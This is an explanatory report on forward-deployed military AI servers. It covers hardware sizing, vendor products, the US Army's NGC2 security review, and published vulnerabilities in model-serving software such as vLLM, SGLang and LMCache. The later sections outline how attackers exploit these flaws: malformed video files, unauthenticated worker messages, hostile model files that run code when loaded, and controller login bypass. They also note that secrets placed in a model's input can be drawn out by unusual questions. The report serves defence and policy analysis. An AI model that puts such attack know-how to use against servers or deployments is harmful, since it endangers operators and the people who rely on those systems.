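# Forward-deployed AI servers: cyber attack, power loss and physical capture

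## What a forward AI server is and why armies want one

A forward AI server is a computer with graphics processors that runs a language model at or near a forward military base. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user supplies, which lets it answer questions, translate, summarise and draft reports. Most people use language models through a distant data centre. Armies have begun to run some models on servers in hardened shelters (protected tents, cabins, vehicle bodies or shipping containers) so that they keep working when an enemy jams or cuts the link home. This is a form of edge computing, which CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* defines as handling data as near as possible to the place where it arises.

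Hackers can break into a forward AI server, its generator can fail, a drone can hit it, and enemy soldiers can capture it. Software fixes also arrive slowly because the server is often offline. How much these risks matter depends on what is in the shelter and what troops use it for.

### How much memory a model needs

Engineers name models by how many parameters, or learned numbers, they contain, so a 70B model has 70 billion. The file that holds these numbers is called "the weights", and a server has to keep the whole file in the memory of its graphics processors to answer at a useful speed. The memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a 70B model needs 140 GB. Quantization shrinks the file by storing the weights with fewer bits, but it somewhat lowers the quality of the answers.

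| Model | 16 bits per parameter | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |

Real files are slightly larger than these figures. The 4-bit format MXFP4, for example, adds one 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight, or about 37 GB for a 70B model.

Besides the weights, the server needs working memory for each user's text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, they store two lists of numbers in each layer so that they don't have to process the whole text again at every step. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), has 80 layers, and each list holds 8 × 128 numbers of two bytes each. Each token therefore takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, about a third of a megabyte.

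That amount becomes significant when the text gets long. To estimate the cost of ordinary question-and-answer use, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) assumed in *EdgeRunner 20B* that an exchange had 10,890 input tokens (the earlier conversation, some retrieved documents and standing instructions) and 2,625 output tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, such an exchange would take up about 4.4 GB of memory. Ten simultaneous users would need 44 GB, more than the 4-bit weights, bringing the total to roughly 80 GB. The number of soldiers using the server at once can therefore matter as much for the hardware as the choice of model.

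### From the generator to the tablet

Power normally comes from a diesel generator. It passes through power conditioning, the batteries and electronics that smooth the voltage and briefly carry the load if the generator stops. Graphics processors do the model's arithmetic, and disks keep the weights and everything else when the machine is off. Nearly all the electricity the processors draw becomes heat, so the shelter needs cooling, which also takes power.

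Suppose a mechanic types a question about a hydraulic fault into a tablet. The tablet sends it over the base's local network to the serving software, the program that loads the model's weights and answers users' requests. The server searches its document index, a store of local documents, and gives the model the relevant pages of the manual along with the question. The answer then goes back to the tablet. All of this happens on the base, without the radio or satellite link to the outside. The server uses that link, when it works, to exchange data with headquarters and collect updates.

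Running without that outside link, or with one that is jammed, intermittent or slow, is called disconnected operation. An air gap is stricter because there is deliberately no network connection to outside systems. Software can still get in. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains that the customer downloads it on a connected machine and carries it across on a portable drive. Google's portable appliance also has no time server, according to Google Cloud, so the customer has to supply one. A wrong clock can disrupt logs and security certificates.

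The documents and logs on most forward AI servers are probably more valuable to an enemy than the model. An open-weight file is no secret, but weights that an army has retrained on its own documents are more sensitive, and so are adapters, the small files of extra weights that specialise a base model for a task. The document index may contain orders, maps and intelligence reports. Logs record who signed in and, if the operators choose to keep this, what people asked. An enemy could learn a good deal from those questions about what a staff was planning. Google's appliance keeps its audit log on board until someone copies it off by hand over a working connection. The server also relies on keys to unlock its encrypted disks, and Google ships these on hardware tokens, separately from the appliance.

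### Why the cloud is not enough

The simplest reason to put an AI server near the front is that the link to a distant data centre may be unavailable. For two decades American forces fought mainly in the Middle East, against opponents who could do little to disrupt their communications. Ukraine, by contrast, has faced Russian electronic warfare, and its experience suggests that a capable enemy would attack cloud systems first, according to Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*. An enemy can also destroy the data centre itself. The Washington Times (2026) reported in July that Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf region had increased the military's interest in small, scattered ones.

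Delay is a fairly weak reason to run language models on a forward server. In Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI*, Bala Selvam, chief technical officer of the US special operations command for the Pacific, complains that 9,000 miles separate the regional command's Hawaii headquarters from its second-largest data centre. Light in optical fibre covers that distance and back in about 145 milliseconds. A cloud model that produces 155 tokens a second, the rate that FitzGerald and colleagues give for OpenAI's GPT-5, needs about two seconds for a 300-token answer, so the distance adds little to the wait for a typed question. Video and sensor feeds are slowed more because they fill a narrow satellite link, and Selvam's complaint is largely about moving that sort of data.

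Secrecy is the older constraint. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that security rules keep classified data off public networks in peacetime as well as in war. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), Johansson and Riihonen of Tampere University in Finland looked at what an army could build on Microsoft's commercial cloud. They concluded that summarising and drafting were ready for use, but that serious concerns remained about access and operations security. Operations security means keeping an enemy from working out plans from small traces, such as a stream of questions to an outside company.

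Suppliers have their own reservations. OpenAI has stated that its military contracts would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, since that would require deployment at the edge. Anthropic has argued that a model with wrong or missing data may fill the gaps with false information, which is a hazard on a server that has lost its feeds. An army that wants to run a model without the supplier's consent or connection will tend to choose an open-weight one. The chipmaker Nvidia is seeking these customers. Its *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes US agencies adapting the company's open Nemotron models inside their own closed systems, on software from the data company Palantir.

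Armies have not abandoned the cloud, however. Joshua Hobgood of Amazon Web Services (AWS), who worked with Selvam on small computing nodes for single battalions, said they had assumed a working connection up to the point of conflict, with most of the AI work done in the cloud. The two later concluded that smaller models could do more of that work on site. Eric Hanft of the software company Ditto objects to making users depend on a server at all. Ditto's product, which the US Marines are evaluating, links phones, radios and drones directly to one another. But a 70B model will not fit on a phone, so users of models that size still depend on a server, and the single point of failure moves from a distant data centre to a nearby container.

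### Can a small model do the work?

The most detailed public evidence comes from EdgeRunner AI, an American company that sells models that run on local machines. Its EdgeRunner 20B is a retrained version of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open-weight model. To make the training data, FitzGerald and colleagues cut military documents into chunks and had one language model summarise each document. A second model wrote questions and answers from the chunks, and a third accepted, corrected or rejected each pair. This produced 1.6 million records. After more than 40 training runs, the team chose a version and compressed it to the 4-bit MXFP4 format.

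They then compared it with GPT-5, at the time one of the leading cloud models, on four sets of questions. A former US Army cyber specialist wrote one set by hand. Language models helped draft the other three, and three Army officers checked them. Both models ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which sets how long a model works through a problem before it answers. Another model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, graded the answers.

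| Test set (number of questions) | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (180) | tie | tie | EdgeRunner better |
| Combat medic (446) | tie | tie | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations (142) | tie | tie | tie |
| General military knowledge (5,000) | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner better | EdgeRunner better |

EdgeRunner 20B's three wins, seven ties and two losses are a good result for a model that fits on a laptop. But a "tie" means only that the test found no statistically significant difference, and with 142 questions it would miss a large one. At medium effort, for example, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on the cyber set, and that counts as a tie. The most worrying result for a medic is that it made about 69% more errors than GPT-5 on the combat medic set at high effort.

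There are other reasons for caution. The company keeps the test questions secret for security reasons, though it offers US military staff an audit, and it publishes only relative error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether both models were nearly perfect or both mediocre. Three of the four test sets came from a modified version of the pipeline that produced the training data. The team removed exact and near duplicates but acknowledges that some bias may remain. The models were also given no system prompt, so the tests probably reward memorised doctrine, which is what the retraining supplied. A weakness in recalling doctrine, in GPT-5 or any other model, might matter less on a server with a good document index. Still, the result shows that a small local model can come close to a much larger remote one of the same year at narrow military question-answering.

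On a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer graphics processor, gpt-oss-20b produced 262 tokens a second, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the network. On a MacBook Air it produced 23. But gpt-oss-20b uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, while a conventional 70B model uses all of them. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a 70B model would not fit in the RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory, so it needs a proper server.

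### What companies sell, and what others have checked

Forward AI servers now range from suitcase-sized units to installations that draw as much power as a small power station produces. Nearly all public information about them comes from the companies that sell them.

Armada, a San Francisco company, sells a range of modular data centres called the Galleon. Armada's *Galleon. Edge Computing, Redefined* lists a suitcase-sized unit, a 20-foot container with three racks of computers, a 40-foot one with five, and a megawatt-scale version. The company advertises bulletproof walls, cameras, remote management over Starlink satellites and, for the 20-foot and 40-foot containers, a configuration with no outside connection. A machine can't be managed remotely while it is disconnected. In 2025 a Galleon took part in the naval exercise UNITAS, ashore and then aboard a US warship. The workloads that Armada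 (2025) names are Microsoft servers for the Navy's enterprise services and a program that took in data from robotic craft and other sources, and neither is a language model. The admiral in command praised modular data centres afterwards, and Armada says that the Galleon passed "rigorous testing" under an agreement with a Navy information warfare centre, but neither statement comes with measurements.

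In July 2026 Palantir and Armada announced containers with Nvidia's B300 processors and open-weight models. TechRadar's *Palantir debuts 'war' data center in a container* (2026) describes units with their own storage, networking and cooling that can run fully isolated, but notes that there is no public independent verification of their battlefield performance. These machines are far bigger than a 70B model requires. Pattanaik's *Nvidia and Palantir unveil joint sovereign AI OS reference solution* (2026) reports that a reference design the two companies published in March puts eight B300-generation processors in each system. Eight of these processors have more than 2,000 GB of memory in total, and a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB at 4 bits. The range from 13B to 70B therefore describes only the class of forward AI server that a small unit might power and move, and armies can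 bring larger models forward. The largest version in Armada's *Sovereign AI Infrastructure for Military Applications* has 576 graphics processors and a load of 2.2 megawatts.

The arms company Anduril and AWS showed a mobile data centre on 30 June 2026. It puts AWS Outposts, racks that run Amazon's cloud software locally, into Anduril's Menace-I container. Anduril says that two people without special training can set it up in under ten minutes, and that Menace-I has run for more than 50,000 hours over three years (ExecutiveBiz, *Anduril Selected as AWS Preferred Edge Provider for Defense*, 2026). An Anduril executive told reporters that customers in the war with Iran were deploying it, according to DefenseScoop's *AWS, Anduril debut new tactical data center offering* (2026). US Marines flew a Menace-I slung under a helicopter in August 2025, but the account in ASDNews' *Menace-I Brings Petabyte-Scale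 Processing to the Warfighter at the Tactical Edge* (2025) is in Anduril's words. The Washington Times wrote in July 2026 that both systems had been "independently tested in combat environments", but it named no tester, and the phrase may mean only that each had been used without the other.

Not every rack in such a container is suited to language models. AWS (2026) put a new single-rack Outposts on sale in September with up to 2,688 virtual processors and 100 TB of storage, but none of the machine types it listed as supported had graphics processors. Anduril offers graphics processors in a larger version of Menace-I, and it also offers multi-rack installations for AI.

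Google's air-gapped appliance is the smallest of these products with a detailed public description. It weighs about 45 kg, two people can carry it, and the case holds three server blades, a network switch and a power supply with a spare. It works in a tent but not on the move. At an Air Force exercise on Guam in July 2025, airmen used it for transcription, translation and summaries without an outside connection, and loaded hundreds of pages of technical manuals so a model could help with repairs. This account comes from *Google Distributed Cloud at the edge powers U.S. Air Force Mobility Guardian*, by two Google employees (Najmi and Kobuke, 2025). Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced in May 2025 that the appliance had received US Department of Defense authorization at Impact Level 6, which covers data classified Secret. This kind of authorization concerns security controls, not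 whether the model's answers are right or how long the appliance survives under fire.

### What there is to protect, and from whom

Security engineers sort harms under three goals. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that nobody changes data or software without permission. On a forward AI server this includes the weights and the document index, since a change to either can alter the answers without any visible fault. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. These goals conflict more sharply in a tent than in a data centre. Keeping the disk key on a separate token protects the documents from a thief, but if the generator stops at night and the soldier with the token is elsewhere, the server may stay locked when power returns. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that an operator can program a Galleon to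 erase its data while sending it to another container in the network. This protects confidentiality, but the troops beside the Galleon lose their server, and the transfer needs a working link, which a forward base may not have at that moment.

Two of the four recurring kinds of attacker are remote intruders and insiders. A remote intruder comes in over a network, through the satellite link, the local radio or a user's tablet. An air gap closes the satellite route but leaves the tablets. An insider already has access, and a small deployment gives a few people a lot of it. With Google's appliance, for example, the customer's own operators manage logins, networking and updates, often far from anyone who could check their work.

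The supplier is harder to keep out. Google's staff install the appliance's software before delivery and wipe the machine when it comes back, and the model, the serving software and the processors may each come from a different company. An attacker who has broken into one of these firms can send something harmful with an ordinary delivery, even if the firm isn't hostile. The last attacker is the raider, who reaches the shelter with soldiers or a munition. Commercial data centres seldom have to plan for this. A drone can put the server out of service in a second, and soldiers can take the disks away and spend years trying to read them.

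## The US Army's security review of its new command network, 2025 to 2026

The US Army ran into the problems of insiders and suppliers early in developing Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that connects soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders. NGC2 replaces older systems that each served one function, such as artillery or logistics, with a single pool of data. Some of its computers go forward with the troops, so forward AI servers are likely to be part of it. In September 2025, the official responsible for authorizing its prototype warned that the Army should treat the prototype as a "very high risk".

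NGC2 has four layers, according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The last column below shows where the parts of a forward AI server would probably fit.

| Layer | Purpose | Funds requested for fiscal 2026 | Part of a forward AI server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Tools that soldiers use to see the battlefield and plan | $215 million | The screen where a user types a question |
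| Data | A common source of data for the applications, with AI services | $140 million | The model and the document index |
| Infrastructure | Computers and storage, with or without a cloud connection | $1,211 million | The server itself |
| Transport | Radios and satellite links | $1,742 million | The links to tablets and to headquarters |

The infrastructure layer would therefore host the server, and the data layer would supply most of what runs on it. Each layer has its own Army program manager, so one group buys the server and another decides which documents go on it.

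The Army is delivering the hardware first. In September 2026, III Armored Corps in Texas began to receive the infrastructure and transport layers, including servers that process data in forward areas, with the other two layers to follow (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The Army also wants AI models on such machines. Joe Welch, who runs the Army's purchases of command systems, spoke of letting soldiers and developers "fine-tune models at the edge", which means retraining them near the front (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). A separate Army project plans a "Model Armory" of AI models that work without a connection, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *New Army Acting CIO Pushes AI From Enterprise to Tactical Edge*.

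### The memo of 5 September 2025

On 18 July 2025, the U.S. Army announced that it had chosen a team led by Anduril, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners, to build the prototype (*Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). Seven weeks later, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed an internal memo about the prototype. Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and Stone (2025) reported further details for Reuters in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*.

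Chiulli found that any authorized user could access all applications and data, regardless of their clearance or whether their job required it. The system did not log what users did, so someone could misuse classified information without leaving a record. It also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

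Those last figures are hard to interpret because scanning tools typically flag every component with a known weakness, even ones that an application never uses. A list of 200 may contain only a few serious problems or many. The Army did not yet know which, and this was a large part of Chiulli's complaint.

Together, the gaps meant that an intruder who got in through one weak application or stolen password might have reached everything, and the Army would have had little chance of noticing. Chiulli warned of an adversary gaining "persistent undetectable access". He also blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, as Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

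### Why pooled documents make these gaps worse

Chiulli wrote about a command network, so applying the lessons to a language model server is partly inference. But the same three gaps would do more damage on a server that answers questions from a shared document index.

A soldier who has too much access to ordinary files still has to know that a document exists, find it and read it. A model server finds and reads documents for the user. Suppose a mechanic asks when the trucks have to be ready. If the index contains next week's operation order, the search may return it as the best match, and the mechanic then learns the time and place of an attack without meaning to. An insider looking for secrets could collect in an afternoon what would once have taken weeks of reading.

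The usual remedy is attribute-based access control. Every document carries labels, such as its classification and the units allowed to read it, and every user has matching attributes, such as a clearance and a role. On a model server, the check has to come before the model reads anything:

1. When staff add a document to the index, each passage inherits the document's labels.
2. When a user signs in, the server looks up that user's attributes.
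3. The search discards every passage that the user may not read.
4. The model receives only the passages that remain, along with the question.

Telling the model to keep secrets is a much weaker protection, because the secret text is already in the model's input and an unusual question may draw it out. Even with correct filtering, several harmless passages can add up to a sensitive answer. A disconnected server may also have an old list of users and keep admitting someone whose access headquarters has withdrawn. Filtering doesn't protect the secrets in a model or adapter that the Army has retrained on secret documents, because everyone who uses it uses the same weights. If soldiers retrain models near the front, as Welch hopes, each adapter will need its own access rule, at least as strict as the rule for the most secret document in its training data.

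A missing log also matters more on an AI server than on a file server, where investigators can at least see which documents exist and who had permission to open them. A model writes a new answer each time, so to find out what a user learned, investigators need the question, the passages the search returned, the answer and the version of the model. They need the same record to trace a wrong answer back to a bad document. The log takes up little space. The typical exchange that FitzGerald and colleagues assumed has about 13,500 tokens, or roughly 54 kilobytes of English text, so a thousand exchanges a day would fill about 20 GB in a year. Protecting the log is harder than storing it, because an enemy who captured the server would want it too. The server therefore has to encrypt the log, and operators have to copy it elsewhere when they can.

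Unassessed applications are dangerous on any shared computer. On a model server, a weak application may share the machine with the document index and the weights, and an intruder who takes control of it could read the index or alter the weights. Strict separation between programs would limit the damage, but a system that lets every user reach every application has little of it. The serving software can also have flaws.

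### What the companies and the Army replied

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. A Palantir spokesperson said no vulnerabilities had been found in the Palantir platform. That may well be true, but it answers only part of the memo. The flaw counts Stone reported were for outside applications, and a system can show everything to everyone even if its code has no errors.

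Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters in early October, four weeks after the memo, that many of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix and that probably just one application still had vulnerabilities. In an earlier statement, he described the memo as part of a process that had helped the Army and the vendor sort and reduce the risks (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

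These replies are plausible for the code flaws, since developers can often fix a faulty component quickly, but they are harder to accept for access control. Later that month Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, still described attribute-based access control and data labelling as goals in GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. The Army may have put simpler restrictions in place by then. Neither the Army nor the companies backed their replies with test results, so outsiders largely have to trust that the repairs were made.

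Garciga also said Palantir's cloud service, on which NGC2 relies, might soon receive a "continuous authority to operate". Normally an official approves a particular version of a system, and a major change needs a new approval. Under a continuous authority, the developer can release updates as they are ready, as long as its methods and monitoring stay sound. This speeds up repairs but makes the Army more dependent on the supplier's own checks.

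In December 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported that the defence bill then before Congress would withhold half of NGC2's development funds until the Army had reported on the system. Chiulli became acting chief information officer after Garciga retired. Chiulli's plans include "Project Gatekeeper", which would use AI to check vendors' code and offer participating companies quicker authorizations, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Targets New DevSecOps Initiative to Speed Code Reviews*.

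### Fort Irwin, July 2026

Ten months after the memo, about 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 into the Mojave Desert for a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin, California. By then the network had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. In June the Army had chosen Anduril's Lattice software as the common data layer for both divisions that were testing rival versions, as DefenseScoop reported in *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). Sharing one data layer lets the Army correct a bad access rule everywhere at once, but it also lets a mistake spread everywhere.

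The Army's security practice had changed. Rey told reporters that teams now scan new software continuously, as they add it and while soldiers use it. Welch said that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. This directly addresses Chiulli's finding about unassessed applications. Army leaders also told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with the memo.

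In recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators worked out whether an attacker had compromised it. This is good evidence that the monitoring has some effect, but it would be stronger if the Army had said what the investigators found, because a false alarm can also do harm. If the quarantined program were the serving software on a forward AI server, every user would lose the model at once, perhaps during a battle and with no investigator within reach.

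Availability was the weaker side of the exercise. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of connection problems. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup, which Axios attributes to unfamiliarity with the new tablets rather than distrust of the network. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), based on four days at the exercise, adds that some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed and that equipment overheated. Soldiers kept an antenna working by cooling it with a T-shirt soaked in iced water.

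An early version of the tablet software made troops repeatedly enter long passwords, in combat gloves and in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that a soldier signs in once and other checks run in the background. The new design is probably safer in practice, since people find ways around a control they can't use. But it makes the background checks more important if an enemy picks up a tablet that is still signed in.

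Neither Axios nor DefenseScoop describes a test of the memo's first two findings, such as a check of whether a soldier could still open data above his clearance or whether the log would have recorded it.

### Tests that remained

GAO's main criticisms in August 2026 were that the Army had neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the total cost for the network, which it hopes to supply to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO also summarised the Army's own evaluation of a test in January and February 2026, which reported progress in all four layers. The infrastructure hardware had supported the software, and the radio and satellite links had held up, though the test had not stressed them fully.

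The evaluators left several assessments for later events, including how the data layer and the cloud work together when an enemy blocks or degrades the connection, what vulnerabilities the system has, and how well it would survive new threats. These are some of the most important tests for a forward AI server. The Army may have learned something about lost connections from the failures at Fort Irwin, but an accidental outage is a poor substitute for a planned test, in which engineers cut the link for a set time and measure what still works and which data is out of date when the link returns.

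The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, has no chapter on NGC2, which is unsurprising because the prototype was about ten weeks old when that fiscal year ended. The report does cover an older server system for Army command posts. The Army did not test that system that year, and DOT&E stopped overseeing it in July 2025 because the testing needed for its deployment decisions was complete.

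The office's general results are more useful. It rated six of 12 systems of various kinds as survivable under attack, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable, mainly because of weaknesses to cyber attack. It also found the testing wholly or partly inadequate in ten of the 26 evaluations it reviewed. One cause was a lack of operational testing before early fielding.

### Fielding first and securing later

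After the Fort Irwin exercise, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued that the greatest danger to national defence is "not moving fast enough" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division at the exercise, told Axios that "it would take forever" if the Army built the whole system first and then took it apart for security scans.

This argument has considerable merit. Chiulli's review came seven weeks into the contract, when changes were still fairly cheap, and developers seem to have repaired much of the code within a month. The password problem came up because soldiers were using the tablets, and a longer laboratory review might never have found it. In war, the older, separate systems also made commanders wait for information that another part of the army already had.

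The case against is partly that the Army has a growing amount to defend. In October 2026 it awarded $93.6 million to nine companies for more NGC2 applications, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026). Col. John Hosey, the Army's chief of cyber, said at a conference that it is difficult to field technology quickly and then have to defend it, as the military communications association AFCEA reported. Welch has acknowledged that later units will have less time to prepare than the two test divisions did, DefenseScoop reported in *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army's battlefield network modernization plans*.

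The stronger objection is that some protections are much harder to add late. A developer can fix a flaw in one application with an update, but access control needs a label on every document, and the longer an army pools unlabeled documents, the more it has to go back and label. Nobody can recreate a log that the system never kept, so if someone did misuse the early prototype, the Army may never find out.

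On balance, the NGC2 record supports giving soldiers unfinished software in exercises and repairing it as problems appear. It gives much less support to sending a server full of pooled documents to a forward base before its access rules and logs work. The quick repairs of 2025 are a poor guide to how fast such a server would be fixed, because developers made them to a prototype in the United States. A server operating without a network connection could wait far longer for the same fix.

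## Published flaws in the software that serves models

Many of the pending fixes for a forward AI server are repairs to public software. An army that runs an open-weight model can also use free serving software, such as vLLM or SGLang, whose code anyone can read. When developers repair a serious flaw, they usually publish a notice describing it, which an enemy can also read. The flaw gets a catalogue number that begins with CVE and often a severity score from 0 to 10.

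These programs change quickly. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* lists 584 changes from 270 contributors, 76 of them new. With that much new code, an update that fixes one flaw may well introduce another.

### The path of one question

The mechanic's question about a hydraulic fault passes through several programs before it reaches a graphics processor. The usual design at each stage depends on an assumption that an attacker may be able to make false.

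| Stage | What happens | What the design assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet | The mechanic signs in and types the question | The person holding the tablet is the person who signed in |
| Base network | Radio or cable carries the question to the server | Only the army's own devices are on this network |
| Serving software | It reads the request and prepares it for the model | The sender has permission and the request is well formed |
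| Worker processes | Parts of the serving software, often one for each graphics processor, exchange data | Every message comes from another part of the same program |
| Software container | It separates the serving software from the rest of the machine | A program inside cannot get out |
| Driver | It passes instructions to the graphics processor | The program above it has not been taken over |
| Graphics processor | It does the arithmetic, with the weights and the user's text in its memory | No other program can read that memory |

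Attackers often don't need permission to send requests to the software. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reports that vLLM has no authentication by default, so it accepts requests from anyone who can reach it.

A software container (unrelated to the shipping container that may surround the server) is a set of restrictions that keep a program away from the machine's other programs and files. All the software containers on a machine normally share one kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in the kernel can let a program out of its container. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Most of these probably affect parts of Linux that a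 model server never uses, but an intruder needs only one working flaw to get out of a container.

AI servers also have a weak point that ordinary servers lack: the tool that gives serving software access to the graphics processor from inside its container. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's version of this tool that let a program escape its container and take over the host machine. The attacker first had to get a hostile container onto the machine, which an air gap would not prevent if the container came in with an ordinary software delivery.

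### Flaws open to anyone on the network

The worst of the recent vLLM flaws, CVE-2026-22778, became public on 2 February 2026. It combines two faults in how vLLM handles images and video. One reveals where the program keeps things in memory, and the other lets a malformed file overwrite part of that memory. Together they let an attacker run commands on the server. Orca Security gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it Critical because an attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the flaw affects versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, which fixes it. Orca knew of no confirmed attacks when it wrote.

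An attacker needs a connection to a server running a model that accepts video. A text-only model such as Llama 3.3 70B would not be at risk, but an army that wants help with drone footage would choose one that accepts video. GitLab warns that the attack remains feasible even with vLLM's own access key turned on. An air gap would keep out someone on the internet, but not someone who has a signed-in tablet or control of another machine on the base.

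In November 2026, an intruder exploited a similar flaw in SGLang to run code on a server at NEAR AI, a company that runs AI models for paying customers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how the intruder went on to reach other parts of the company's infrastructure. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system. The logs contained two customers' access keys.

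The most important finding for an army is that on 8 November the intruder could have watched users' requests as the server processed them. On a forward AI server, those requests would be a staff's questions about its own plans. The intruder could even have watched requests in NEAR AI's confidential mode, which relies on confidential computing to encrypt data in memory. This encryption is meant to keep out the machine's owner and other programs on it. It presumably gave little protection here because the intruder had taken over the serving software, which has to work on readable text.

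In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a flaw in LMCache that had no fix at the time. LMCache saves the lists of numbers that a model stores for each token, so that a server can reuse them when the same text comes up again. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, lets an attacker without an account run code, but only if administrators have made one part of LMCache reachable from other machines. An air gap helps as much as it does against the vLLM flaw. Keeping LMCache's connections inside the server protects it better, and requires a change of settings but no update.

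Some flaws spread because developers copy code. Oligo Security traced one to Meta's software for running its Llama models, where worker processes exchanged messages in a format that can carry commands as well as data. The receiving process did not check who had sent a message, so anyone who could reach that connection could run code. Meta repaired the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, in October 2024. Oligo then found nearly the same code, sometimes copied line for line, in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and two other projects, according to The Hacker News (2025). An army that keeps a second serving program in reserve, in case the first proves unsafe, may therefore get less protection than it expects.

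The original flaw has two published severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3. Neither can be right for every server, because the danger depends mainly on whether outsiders can reach the internal connection, which the administrators of a particular base can check.

### Flaws that arrive with a model

An air gap gives much weaker protection against a hostile model file. Some models come with small programs that tell the serving software how to run them, and vLLM has a setting that blocks these programs. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, vLLM ignored the setting for two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, and ran the programs anyway. Rapid7 lists a severity of 8.8 and describes the flaw as an incomplete repair of two earlier ones. Nvidia is promoting its Nemotron models to US agencies, so a forward AI server might run this sort of software, though this doesn't mean that any agency has used the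 vulnerable combination.

To exploit this flaw, an attacker has to get someone to load a hostile model. On an air-gapped server, a soldier would carry the file in on a portable drive, and the hidden program would run when the server loaded it. It would then have trouble sending stolen documents out, but it could still erase them or change them. (Poisoned weights, which alter a model's answers without running any code, are a separate danger.)

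The four vLLM flaws that became public in 2026 and matter most here differ in what an attacker needs:

| Flaw | Affected versions | What an attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22778 | 0.8.3 until 0.14.1 | A connection to a server with a video model | Control of the server |
| CVE-2026-4944 | 0.14.1 | Someone to load a hostile model of either affected family | Control of the server |
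| CVE-2026-41523 | All before 0.22.0 | Someone to load a hostile model while vLLM runs in a mode that skips some checks | Control of the server |
| CVE-2026-116177 | 0.10.2 to 0.24.x | A connection to a server with a Nemotron-VL model | The server runs out of memory |

NVD (2026) recorded the third of these in June, and the last comes from *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026). Running out of memory is less serious than losing control of the server, because no documents leak. But troops who depend on the server during a battle would lose it, and the attacker could repeat the attack after every restart.

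Suppose an army installed version 0.14.1 in February to fix the video flaw, then sent the server forward without a connection. By December, that version was known to have the other three flaws in the table. Administrators could have avoided all three without an update by checking every model before loading it, leaving vLLM in its normal mode and running a text-only model. How an army configures a server can therefore matter as much as how recent its software is.

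### The second computer on the board

The management controller is a small separate computer that can control the server even when its main system is off. The mechanic's question never passes through it. Administrators use it to restart a frozen machine or reinstall its software remotely, which is very useful when the server is in a shelter hundreds of miles away. This remote control also makes it a good target. An intruder who controls it can switch the server off or start it with different software. Security programs on the main system may not detect this, and reinstalling that system does not clean the controller.

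In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, open-source software for these controllers. One class let an attacker bypass the login, and another let a user with few rights gain more. In 2025, CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, listed a flaw in AMI's controller software among those that attackers were known to have exploited.

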